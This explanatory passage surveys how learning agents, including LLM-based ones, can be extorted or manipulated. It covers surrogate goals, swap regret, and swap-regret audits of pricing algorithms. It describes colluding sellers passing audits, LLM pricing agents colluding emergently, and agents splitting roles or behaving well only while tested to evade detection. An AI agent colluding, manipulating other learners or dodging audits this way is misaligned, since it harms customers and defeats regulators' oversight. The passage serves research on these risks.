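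The definition of influence also has a weakness. It measures departures from the other agent's usual behaviour, so that agent's influence averages zero once the baseline matches what it does. Zhou and colleagues update the baseline slowly, using earlier episodes, to make it harder to manipulate. But the baseline would eventually match an extortioner that never changed, and the reciprocal reward would then give the Reciprocator little reason to keep retaliating. Something similar happened in their experiments with a naive learner. Once the learner became predictable, the ordinary reward outweighed the reciprocal reward, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more often, which brought back the reciprocal reward and restored cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

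### Two ideas of fairness

Retaliation needs a standard for what deserves it. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the two players' total, but other definitions are reasonable, and companies that train their agents separately may choose different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate the problem with this game:

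| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that wants the highest total chooses B, while one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible chooses S. If each holds to its principle, both get nothing. In a version of the Coin Game with a similar conflict, approximate tit-for-tat agents punished some moves as defection when those moves followed a different fairness principle. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the same behaviour can look like cooperation to one side and unfair exploitation to the other, even when everyone's payoffs are fully transparent.

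Stastny and colleagues modified approximate tit-for-tat to accept several principles. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner is merely following a different principle. If so, it picks again at random from its own list. Cooperation then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. However, a flexible agent ends up with whatever a stubborn partner insists on. The researchers consider this trade-off between avoiding conflict and avoiding exploitation fundamental.

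The modified agent could still recognise the factor-3 extortioner. Both players are in the same position in the prisoner's dilemma, so the usual impartial principles all imply equal cooperation, and none justifies a split of 3.73 to 1.91. In a game where the players' positions differ, an extortioner could choose the principle that favours it and present its demand as fair.

### A harmless target for threats

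Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage when deterrence fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and a 2017 post by Tobias Baumann named it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who faces death threats and decides to care as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across as about staying alive. An extortioner can now threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if it carries out that threat.

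In Christiano's example, the agent could treat the extortioner burning $500 of its own money as just as bad as a cyberattack that costs the extortioner $500. If the agent refused one of ten demands, its owner would lose $900 instead of $1,050, because burning the money would not harm the owner. The extortioner would still keep $400. The saving is larger when the threatened harm is far greater than the demand. If Alice burned $500 instead of pressing her button, Bob would keep his $10,000.

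Surrogate goals are deliberately designed to leave the extortioner's profit unchanged. Baumann warns that a policy that hurts extortioners, such as never paying, gives them a reason to punish agents for adopting it, and that they would aim this punishment at what the agent really cares about. A surrogate goal that makes threats neither more nor less attractive avoids this risk, but it does not stop the payments.

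It works only under demanding conditions:

- The extortioner must believe that the agent cares about the substitute. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that observers infer an agent's goals largely from its behaviour, but an agent that kept trying to prevent platinum spheres would waste resources. He hopes that developers can make an AI system's goals visible in some other way.
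- The substitute must suit the extortioner at least as well as the original target. The extortioner may know privately that the original threat is cheaper to carry out. A more tempting substitute would compensate for that, but would also weaken the agent's bargaining position.
- One act must not threaten both goals. "Prevent murder" would be a poor substitute for someone who fears being killed, because a death threat covers both.
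- The agent should ignore the substitute when there is no threat. One way to ensure this is to activate the goal only in response to threats, but then the agent again has to distinguish threats from trade.

### When both sides would accept

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a way of changing the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever the original strategies were. Players can therefore benefit without agreeing on what is fair. For example, two programs can make their usual demands and, if these clash, switch to a less destructive outcome that both have proposed.

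*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes another kind, in which the players agree to settle a dispute through a "token" version of the conflict. In its example, a player who would have received v from the real conflict receives 0.6v + 2 from the token one, which is more whenever v is below 5. The formula keeps the payoffs in the same order and shrinks the gaps between them in proportion, so the players have reason to make the same choices as before.

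Players may reject a change that would benefit all of them. DiGiovanni points out that if conflict becomes less harmful, a player may make higher demands, and others, expecting this, may refuse to take part. One proposed condition is that each agent's demands stay the same whether or not its counterpart participates. It may also matter when the demands are set. An agent that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal still has a reason to be careful, because it cares about that goal. If its owner sets the demands first, knowing that future threats will be harmless, the owner has less reason for restraint.

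### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals, reported in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, each with a real threat and a substitute that is equally expensive to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the substitute is to burn the money that spreading them would have cost.

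The aim was for a model to give in to the substitute threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the real one. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was to fine-tune the model to respond to substitute threats as it had to real ones. The other two split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a substitute threat, then rewrote it as the real threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, because the model might be less likely to give in if the conversation showed that no real harm would follow. One of these two methods also used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

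Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step methods came close, and the prompt did much worse. The three-step methods had the fewest side effects, changing the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percent in scenarios where money might burn without any threat, compared with about 9 percent for the fine-tuned models. But they did not work with every model. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

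The models, which also included Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. In preliminary tests, some seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to get varied and sensible responses before they could test surrogate goals. A developer who wants an agent that refuses threats may therefore be starting with either kind of model.

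No extortioner took part, so the experiment tested only how the target responds. It did not test whether a real extortioner would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead. For more complicated situations, the researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract by threatening the surrogate goal, compared with threatening the original one.

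## The view that the learning algorithm should be one that cannot be manipulated

An agent can't follow a rule against giving in to extortion that it doesn't recognise. Some computer scientists and economists avoid this problem by looking for learning algorithms that provably limit how much any opponent can gain by steering what the agent learns. The limit holds whether or not the opponent makes threats, and even if it knows exactly how the algorithm works.

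Learning algorithms that cannot be manipulated exist, and they would have prevented some of the heaviest losses in the experiments with opponent shaping. But an agent that uses one will still give in to an extortioner who reliably punishes every refusal, because these algorithms are only proven to stop an opponent from earning more than it could by openly committing to a strategy.

### Regret

Suppose a learner and an opponent play the same game for T rounds. In round t the opponent plays aₜ and the learner plays bₜ, which earns the learner u(aₜ, bₜ). The learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best fixed action throughout:

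regret = max over b of Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A no-regret algorithm keeps this quantity growing more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which picks each action with a probability proportional to

(1 + η)^(what the action would have earned so far)

With η = 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have earned a point. The comparison treats the opponent's moves as fixed, as a naive learner does, so in the prisoner's dilemma a no-regret algorithm that chooses afresh each round learns to defect.

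Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, examine mean-based algorithms, a class that includes multiplicative weights. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. In a game of T rounds, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner plays the lower-scoring action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

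### The Stackelberg value

An opponent could ignore the learning process and commit openly to one strategy, possibly a random mix of actions. The learner would then find its best response. The most the opponent can earn per round in this way is the Stackelberg value, which takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg:

V = max of v(α, b), over every mix α and every b that is a best response to α

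Here v is the opponent's payoff, and if the learner has several best responses, the definition assumes the one that suits the opponent.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get as close as it likes to V against any no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, provided that each of the learner's actions is the single best response to some strategy. A skilled opponent can therefore expect at least V. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn more than V per round by a margin that does not shrink as the game goes on.

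### How old totals mislead a learner

An opponent can manipulate mean-based learners. Deng and colleagues prove this with this game, in which the opponent picks the row and the opponent's payoff is listed first. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would earn the opponent 2 points, but it can't get this outcome by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the opponent earns no more than 0 on average, whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

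Changing strategy halfway through works much better. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the opponent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. For simplicity, let the learner always choose the action with the highest running total. (A real mean-based learner shifts more gradually, but ends up in much the same place.) The totals show what each action would have earned the learner so far:

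| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −449 | −1 | 0 | Right |

During the first half the learner settles on Left. After the switch, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right for the remaining 450. The opponent earns 2 points in each of those 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. If the 0.1 were smaller, Left would lose its lead sooner, and the opponent's average would approach 1.

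In those 450 rounds the opponent always played Bottom, so Mid would have earned the learner 1 point a round instead of 0. But Mid's total included the 500 points it would have lost in the first half of the game, and it only caught up at the very end. The learner's regret doesn't reveal the problem, because the learner earned 0 in total and its best fixed actions, Mid and Right, would also have earned 0.

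The opponent here exploits the learner but doesn't extort it, since it never punishes the learner for refusing anything. Such exploitation can still be very profitable. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues showing that a seller facing a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm can take the buyer's entire gain from trade, which is more than the Stackelberg value.

### A separate record for each action

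Swap regret reveals the mistake. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of each action with some other action, chosen separately for each. If π is a rule that assigns a replacement to every action, then

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

In the example, the learner would have gained 450 points by playing Mid every time it played Right. Its swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is 0.

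Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, which Hartline describes as follows:

1. The learner runs one copy of the no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for Right, for example, recommends what to play whenever the learner would otherwise play Right.
2. In each round the learner chooses probabilities that are consistent with all the recommendations. If it drew an action with these probabilities and then followed the advice of that action's copy, the overall probabilities would stay the same.
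3. After the round, the learner gives each copy the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by the probability with which it played that copy's own action.

In the example, the copy for Left has learned from the first 550 rounds and begins to recommend Right. The copy for Right has hardly any history, and its first data come from rounds in which the opponent plays Bottom. In those rounds Left earns −1, Mid earns 1 and Right earns 0, so this copy soon recommends Mid. The learner moves on to Mid almost at once, and the opponent begins to lose 2 points a round. If the opponent continued with its plan, it would lose nearly 900 points instead of gaining 900.

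### Why low swap regret is enough

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no opponent can do better than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let βᵇ be the share of rounds in which the learner played b, αᵇ the mix of moves the opponent made in those rounds, and ρᵇ the average amount per round the learner could have gained in them by swapping b for a better action.

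If ρᵇ is zero, b was a best response to αᵇ. The opponent's average in those rounds is then something it could also have earned by committing to αᵇ, so it is at most V. If ρᵇ is slightly above zero, the opponent can earn slightly more. In Hartline's version of the proof, adding up the actions gives

opponent's average = Σ βᵇ v(αᵇ, b) ≤ Σ βᵇ (V + C ρᵇ) = V + C r

where r is the swap regret per round and C is a constant that depends on the game. As r shrinks to zero, so does anything the opponent earns above V.

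Ordinary regret gives no such guarantee because it uses only the opponent's mix over the whole game. In the example, that mix was half Top and half Bottom, and Right is one of the best responses to it. But in the rounds when the learner played Right, the opponent played only Bottom, and Right was the wrong response.

Low swap regret is also necessary. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show how to turn any failure to keep it low into a game that an opponent can win. Take a sequence of payoffs on which the learner's swap regret reaches R, and let π be the replacement rule that would have helped it most. In the new game, the opponent's moves give the learner exactly this sequence of payoffs, and the opponent earns half of what the learner would gain by applying π:

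v(a, b) = ½ [u(a, π(b)) − u(a, b)]

The opponent earns R/2 in total by replaying the sequence. It would earn nothing by committing to a fixed strategy, because a learner that gives its best response can't gain by swapping, so V is at most 0. If R grows in proportion to T, so does the opponent's advantage.

The game is artificial because the opponent profits directly from the learner's mistakes. A mean-based agent might never meet such an opponent, but a designer who doesn't know what future opponents will want can't rule one out.

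Ordinary no-regret learning already provides the protection in two common cases: games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only possible swaps are always playing the first, always playing the second, and exchanging them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so low ordinary regret also means low swap regret.

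### Private information and several stages

The result needs a stronger condition when a player has private information or makes several moves in a row, as in bargaining. Mansour and colleagues give the example of a seller and a buyer. In each round the item is worth 0.25 or 0.50 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The seller charges 0 or 1, and the buyer decides whether to buy before seeing the price.

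If the seller commits to charging a price of 1 in a quarter of the rounds, chosen at random, the average price is 0.25, so the buyer always buys and the seller earns 0.25 per round. If the seller charges 1 in half the rounds, the buyer buys only when the item is worth 0.50, and the seller again earns 0.25. No other mix does better, so the Stackelberg value is 0.25.

Now suppose the buyer runs two separate low-swap-regret learners, one for each value. Over 1,200 rounds, the seller gives the item away in the first 600 and charges 1 in the rest.

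- For the learner that handles the value 0.50, the running total for buying climbs to 300, then falls by 0.50 a round. It reaches zero only at the end, so this learner keeps buying.
- For the learner that handles the value 0.25, the total climbs to 150, then falls by 0.75 a round. It reaches zero after 200 rounds of the high price, and this learner stops buying.

The seller earns 1 point a round for 200 rounds, then half a point on average for the last 400. That makes 400 points, or about 0.33 per round. (Mansour and colleagues give 0.375, but their payoffs lead to 0.33, which is still well above 0.25.)

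Neither learner has any swap regret. In the rounds when each was buying, the average price equalled the item's value to that learner, which was 0.50 for one and 0.25 for the other. The seller has in effect charged two prices without knowing the buyer's value. The learner for the higher value would have gained 200 points by stopping when the other did, but separate learners never compare their behaviour with each other's.

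A strategy in such a game is a plan, such as "buy only when the value is high", which makes swap regret hard to define. A buyer that buys half the time at each value might be mixing "always buy" with "never buy", or "buy only at 0.50" with "buy only at 0.25". Swapping one plan for another can give different results depending on which mixture you assume.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, solve this with a measure called profile swap regret. It uses the average record of play, which shows how the two players' strategies varied together over the game. To calculate it:

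1. Split the record into pairs of fixed strategies, xₖ for the learner and yₖ for the opponent, as if the players had spent a share λₖ of the game on each pair.
2. For each pair, find how much more the learner would have earned with its best response to yₖ.
3. Add up these amounts, weighted by λₖ, and use whichever split makes the sum smallest.

As a formula, with x* standing for any strategy the learner could have used,

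profile swap regret = T · min Σₖ λₖ [max over x* of u(x*, yₖ) − u(xₖ, yₖ)]

If the result is zero, the record looks like a series of open commitments by the opponent, to each of which the learner gave its best response. None of these commitments can earn the opponent more than V, so the whole game can't either. If the result grows in proportion to T, no such series matches the record. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the record then earns the opponent more than V for some choice of the opponent's payoffs. Keeping profile swap regret low is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation, even when the learner's payoffs and both players' options are fixed in advance.

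The paper gives an efficient algorithm for keeping profile swap regret low, although computing the exact regret from a record is intractable in general. It also proves that if an algorithm fails the condition, the learner would earn more against some opponent by using one that meets it.

These results assume that the learner sees the opponent's strategy in each round. A learner that sees only what each of its own options would have earned must meet a stricter condition, polytope swap regret, which Mansour and colleagues proposed earlier. The target of a disguised smear campaign would know even less, since it would see only the results of the actions it took. Hartline describes how a learner can estimate the missing payoffs in simple games by sometimes trying each action at random.

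### Protection can arrive slowly

The opponent's possible gain above V is C times the swap regret per round, and C can be very large. Hartline gives this example, here with his small number ε set to 0.01 and the opponent's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right as soon as the opponent plays Up at all. But the preference is weak, so if the learner's swap regret is still 0.001 per round, the opponent can play Up one round in ten while the learner stays on Left, and earn 0.1 per round. In general, if the swap regret is r per round, the opponent can earn r/ε per round, as long as r is no greater than ε.

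To cut the opponent's gain from 0.1 to 0.01, the learner has to reduce its regret to 0.0001. With standard algorithms, this takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

The learner loses only 0.001 per round in this example, a hundredth of what the opponent gains. A developer who cares only about the agent's own earnings could ignore a loss that small. The manipulation matters more if the aim is to stop the opponent from gaining resources or influence.

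### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the opponent's gain to V, which may be high. The three games in which Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model to exploit another show how much this matters. The learner had two actions per round in each game, so a no-regret algorithm would have been enough to enforce the limit:

| Game | Shaper's score | Stackelberg value of one round |
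|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 3 |

Such an algorithm would have removed nearly all of the shaper's gains from exploiting the learner in the first two games, but it would have changed nothing in chicken. A driver who commits to going straight earns 3 points because the other driver's best response is to swerve, and the learner was already swerving.

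Christiano's cyberattack is like chicken in this respect, because paying is the best response to an extortioner committed to punishing every refusal. The extortioner's Stackelberg value is $100 per demand, or almost $150 if it raises the demand. A non-manipulable learner will pay, and its regret will be low because paying is cheaper than refusing. So the approach does not solve implicit extortion when punishment reliably follows each refusal.

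The protection depends on what counts as a round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the punishment for defecting comes in later rounds, so a learner that measures its regret round by round ignores it. If a designer instead treats a whole long game as one round and lets the learner choose among policies, the shaper can commit to an extortionate policy, and the learner's best response is to comply. With Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs, the Stackelberg value then rises from 1 to about 3.67. The shaper actually scored 3.96, so the guarantee would still have prevented the worst of the exploitation, but it would not have prevented extortion.

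A learner may do better if it knows something about what its opponents want. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) study a learner that knows how likely each kind of opponent is and announces its algorithm in advance, so the opponent has to respond to it. They show how to find the no-regret algorithm that earns the learner the most. This algorithm offers each kind of opponent a particular pattern of play, and falls back on a low-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from that pattern. An agent that doesn't have to keep its regret low could go further. In chicken, it could announce that it will always drive straight, and collect the 3 points itself unless the other driver had made the same commitment.

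### Users who mislead their own agents

Even if both agents use no-regret algorithms, a user may gain by giving their own agent false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses users who each tell a learning agent their private costs or preferences and then let the agents play.

In one example, two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity that the firms produce. Each firm reports its cost to its agent, and the agents learn how much to produce:

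| Costs reported | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If the first firm reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more than it should. That would hurt the firm if nothing else changed, but the other agent responds by producing less, so the first firm's profit rises. The honest firm's profit falls by about 44 percent.

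A non-manipulable algorithm would not protect the honest firm. The dishonest firm's profit of 1/32 is exactly its Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn by openly committing to produce 1/4. Misinforming the agent is a way of making that commitment. Kolumbus and Nisan prove something similar for any game in which one player has an action that is always best. That player can gain by misreporting if its Stackelberg value is higher than what it earns when everyone is honest and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

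The second firm has the same incentive to lie. The firms end up in the last row of the table, where neither can gain by changing its report. Both earn less than if they had been honest, while their customers pay a lower price. In other games the outcome is less harmful. In variants of matching pennies, a user can often gain by being the only one to misreport, but once both have settled on their best reports, each earns the same as if both had told the truth. In one game where a player has an action that is always best, both users end up better off than if they had been honest.

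## The view that a standard should be enforced by audit

The owner of a learning agent may see little reason to switch to an algorithm that resists manipulation, because the agent can lose very little even when its opponent gains a lot. Some researchers therefore favour a standard that all agents must meet, and want auditors to check that they do.

### Why owners buy too little resistance

An agent that refuses extortion also protects other agents, because extortioners give up when enough targets refuse. In Christiano's example, the extortioner breaks even when one target in six refuses. But the owner of the agent that refuses bears the whole burden of refusing.

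Suppose an extortioner approaches 600 agents and cannot tell them apart. If more than 100 refused, its demands would stop being profitable, and every owner would be better off once they ended. But if only 30 refuse, the owner of a 31st agent would lose $50 more per demand by refusing than by paying, and the extortioner would carry on. Each owner therefore does better by paying and letting others refuse.

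A law could require enough agents to refuse, which in this example means only slightly more than a sixth of them. But if the extortioner can tell which agents the law covers, it will target the rest, so the law has to cover every agent.

Christiano hinted at a legal route when he commented on a proposal for a "planner" that rewards and punishes learners until they cooperate. He pointed out that the planner was practising implicit extortion, and that the same method could teach a learner to hand over daily protection money. He expected agents that succeed in the real world to have some resistance, either "constitutionally or because of legal protections". He also compared the planner to a legislator, because society would first have to agree on what the planner may punish. A regulator that fines owners until they change their agents would need the same agreement, which is what distinguishes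 its otherwise similar method from extortion.

### The proposal for pricing algorithms

The most developed standard of this kind targets collusion, not extortion. Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level, and learning algorithms can end up doing this without exchanging messages. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement before they punish collusion, so collusion without communication can escape the law.

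In their example, Seller 1's cost is 0.1 per unit and Seller 2's is 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys whichever offers the better deal. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers would earn more in total at 0.60 and 0.66.

Hartline and colleagues propose that every seller's algorithm should have vanishing swap regret, meaning that its swap regret per round shrinks towards zero. They argue that a seller who responds as well as possible to the market is not colluding, whatever the other sellers do. In his later review, Hartline sets out four requirements for a good rule:

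1. It lets sellers use information and optimise their prices.
2. Any seller can comply alone, regardless of what the others do.
3. Compliance does not take an unreasonable amount of computation.
4. The regulator needs only observable data, not source code.

The proposed audit uses records from real sales rather than source code or simulated data. Inspecting source code requires expensive experts, can leak trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Running the algorithm on simulated data can also mislead, because a product may behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions scandal.

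### How the audit works

The algorithm must choose its prices partly at random. In each round it records the probability of each price, the price it drew and the amount it sold. The auditor then works through four steps:

1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. To do this, the auditor divides the sales at the posted price by the probability of posting it, and enters zero for every other price. If the algorithm posts a price one round in twenty, each sale at that price counts as twenty, so the average comes out right over many rounds.
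2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have raised its profit most. The sum of these gains is the estimated swap regret.
3. Repeat the calculation for every production cost in a plausible range and keep the lowest result, since the auditor does not know the true cost.
4. Add a margin of error, and pass the seller if the total is no more than twice the target regret.

The number of rounds this takes depends on the number of price levels k, the highest price p, the minimum probability α of posting each price, the target regret r and the accepted probability of a wrong result δ. Hartline gives its order of magnitude as

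(k p / (α r))² · ln(k/δ)

With 10 prices, a maximum price of 1, and 0.05 for each of the other three quantities, the first factor is 4,000², or 16 million, and the logarithm is about 5.3. The product is about 85 million rounds. That leaves out constant factors, which the 2024 paper includes:

2 (k p / r)² · (1/α + 1)² · ln(2k²/δ)

This comes to about 293 million rounds. With that much data, a seller with regret of at most 0.05 passes with at least 95 percent probability, and one with regret of 0.10 or more fails with the same probability. A seller with a million sales a day would have enough data in about ten months, but one with a hundred a day would need 8,000 years. The formula gives a number of rounds that is certain to be enough, but fewer may work.

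The random prices that the audit requires could make an honest seller fail it. If the algorithm has to post each of 10 prices at least 5 percent of the time, it posts random prices in half its rounds. Hartline and colleagues show that this can raise its regret by as much as 0.5, ten times the target. Lowering the minimum probability to 0.5 percent limits the extra regret to 0.05, but raises the bound to about 27 billion rounds.

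Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, ease this requirement by letting sellers leave out prices they don't want to use. For a missing price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it might have posted, which is the most it could have sold because demand does not rise with the price. A seller whose regret is low even under this pessimistic assumption passes. If the seller cannot supply its probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from the prices it posted over a period, as long as the algorithm changes slowly.

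### Why auditing ordinary regret is not enough

An audit of ordinary regret would miss some collusion. Suppose Seller 1 in the market described above can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 per buyer. No single price would have earned it more than about 0.177, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and swap regret includes that missed gain.

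Sellers can also pass an audit of ordinary regret without any private information. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner, the kind that follows running totals, into charging high prices for a constant share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, and both have vanishing ordinary regret. The learner's owner has no reason to replace it, because customers pay the higher prices.

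A competitor can lead even a seller with low swap regret to charge high prices by committing to a high price itself, because the seller's best response may then be fairly high too. The competitor would fail the audit, because its own price is not a best response. If both sellers have vanishing swap regret, they cannot keep their prices above the competitive level, so the standard works only if it applies to both.

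### How colluding sellers can still pass

Some colluding sellers pass because the auditor does not know their costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers, again with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, that used Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, for a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, Seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

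The researchers suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market. That would replace a pass-or-fail rule with a judgement about each case. Regulators could also require outside vendors' pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

The simulation also shows how precise the audit has to be. With a target regret of 0.05, both sellers would pass even if the auditor knew their costs. Lowering the target to 0.006 raises the bound from 293 million rounds to about 20 billion. But the simulation produced its estimates from only a million rounds, so the bound may be far higher than necessary.

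Better information about costs would not be enough to detect every form of coordination. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, study auctions in which each bidder's bids look competitive on their own, but the random variation in them is correlated across bidders. If two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but only 1/2 when they are always equal, so the seller earns less.

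A swap-regret audit can also miss this coordination. Honest bidders already have some regret because their bids vary in ways the auditor cannot explain, and in Xu and colleagues' simulations the coordination did not increase it. Agents may also coordinate by accident. The researchers gave each of twenty language models three different prompts and had the resulting agents bid. The unexplained parts of the bids were weakly correlated (about 0.05) between agents built on the same model, and almost uncorrelated between agents built on different models. Extortioners could exploit the same weakness by having one agent make demands and another inflict the harm, so that neither agent's record would show that harm follows refusal.

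### What carries over to extortion

The case for a common standard applies to extortion as well, and so does the limit on what an opponent can gain. But the argument that a best response is harmless fails, because the standard would discourage refusal, which deters extortioners. A market regulator wants sellers to respond as well as they can, whereas the best response to extortion is to pay. An agent that always pays therefore passes the audit if each round includes the punishment for refusing. An agent that always refuses has a regret of $50 per demand in Christiano's example. Measured as a share of the $150 harm, that regret is about 0.33, so the agent fails if the auditor's target is 0.05.

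Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit may fail sellers who simply optimise badly. They consider this a minor problem because a seller trying to make a profit has no good business reason to use such an algorithm. However, an owner does have a good reason to use one if it refuses to pay extortioners.

The more successful the extortion, the more easily the extortioner passes an audit. It would save $500 by not carrying out a punishment, so its regret is $50 per demand if the target refuses one demand in ten, $5 if the target refuses one in a hundred, and zero if the target always pays. The audit also relies on honest records, which a criminal is unlikely to keep.

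In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the audit would penalise fair cooperation more than extortion. A player always earns more in the current round by defecting, so only players who always defect have no swap regret. Two players who always cooperate each have a swap regret of 2 points a round. The factor-3 extortioner has a swap regret of about 1.27 against a target that always cooperates, and the target has about 1.64.

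This makes sense for prices, because sellers who cooperate do so at their customers' expense. Hartline and colleagues count as collusion any arrangement that sellers sustain by punishing each other. They also object to algorithms that take account of how others would react to a change of policy. An agent needs that foresight to see that refusing could make an extortioner give up.

The audit would also need far more data than most targets of extortion could provide. Even with only two actions, paying and refusing, and the other quantities as before, the full formula gives about 7 million demands. At one demand a day, that would take almost 20,000 years. To provide this data, the target would also have to refuse at random and suffer the harm each time it refused.

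A regulator could instead charge extortioners for the damage they do. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates this approach for collusion, with penalties based on expected damages. The penalties were largest when prices stayed above the competitive level, and shrank as prices came back down.

In Christiano's example, the extortioner profits by $400 on nine payments of $100. A fine equal to the payments would cancel that profit if the regulator caught the extortioner about 44 percent of the time. If the target refuses only one demand in a hundred, the required rate rises to about 95 percent, so the fine would probably have to be several times the payments. This approach does not require targets to change their behaviour, but someone has to notice the extortion, which is hard when it looks like ordinary customer complaints.

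### Rules in December 2026

No existing rule appears to specifically address the extortion of learning agents. The closest ones concern pricing algorithms. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024, and the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, over alleged collusion. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. In January 2025, senators introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (S.232), which went to the Judiciary Committee.

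California's Assembly Bill 325 comes closest to addressing extortion. It forbids people who use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices, but it does not limit how one agent may steer what another learns. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, but it does not protect the software that acts for them.

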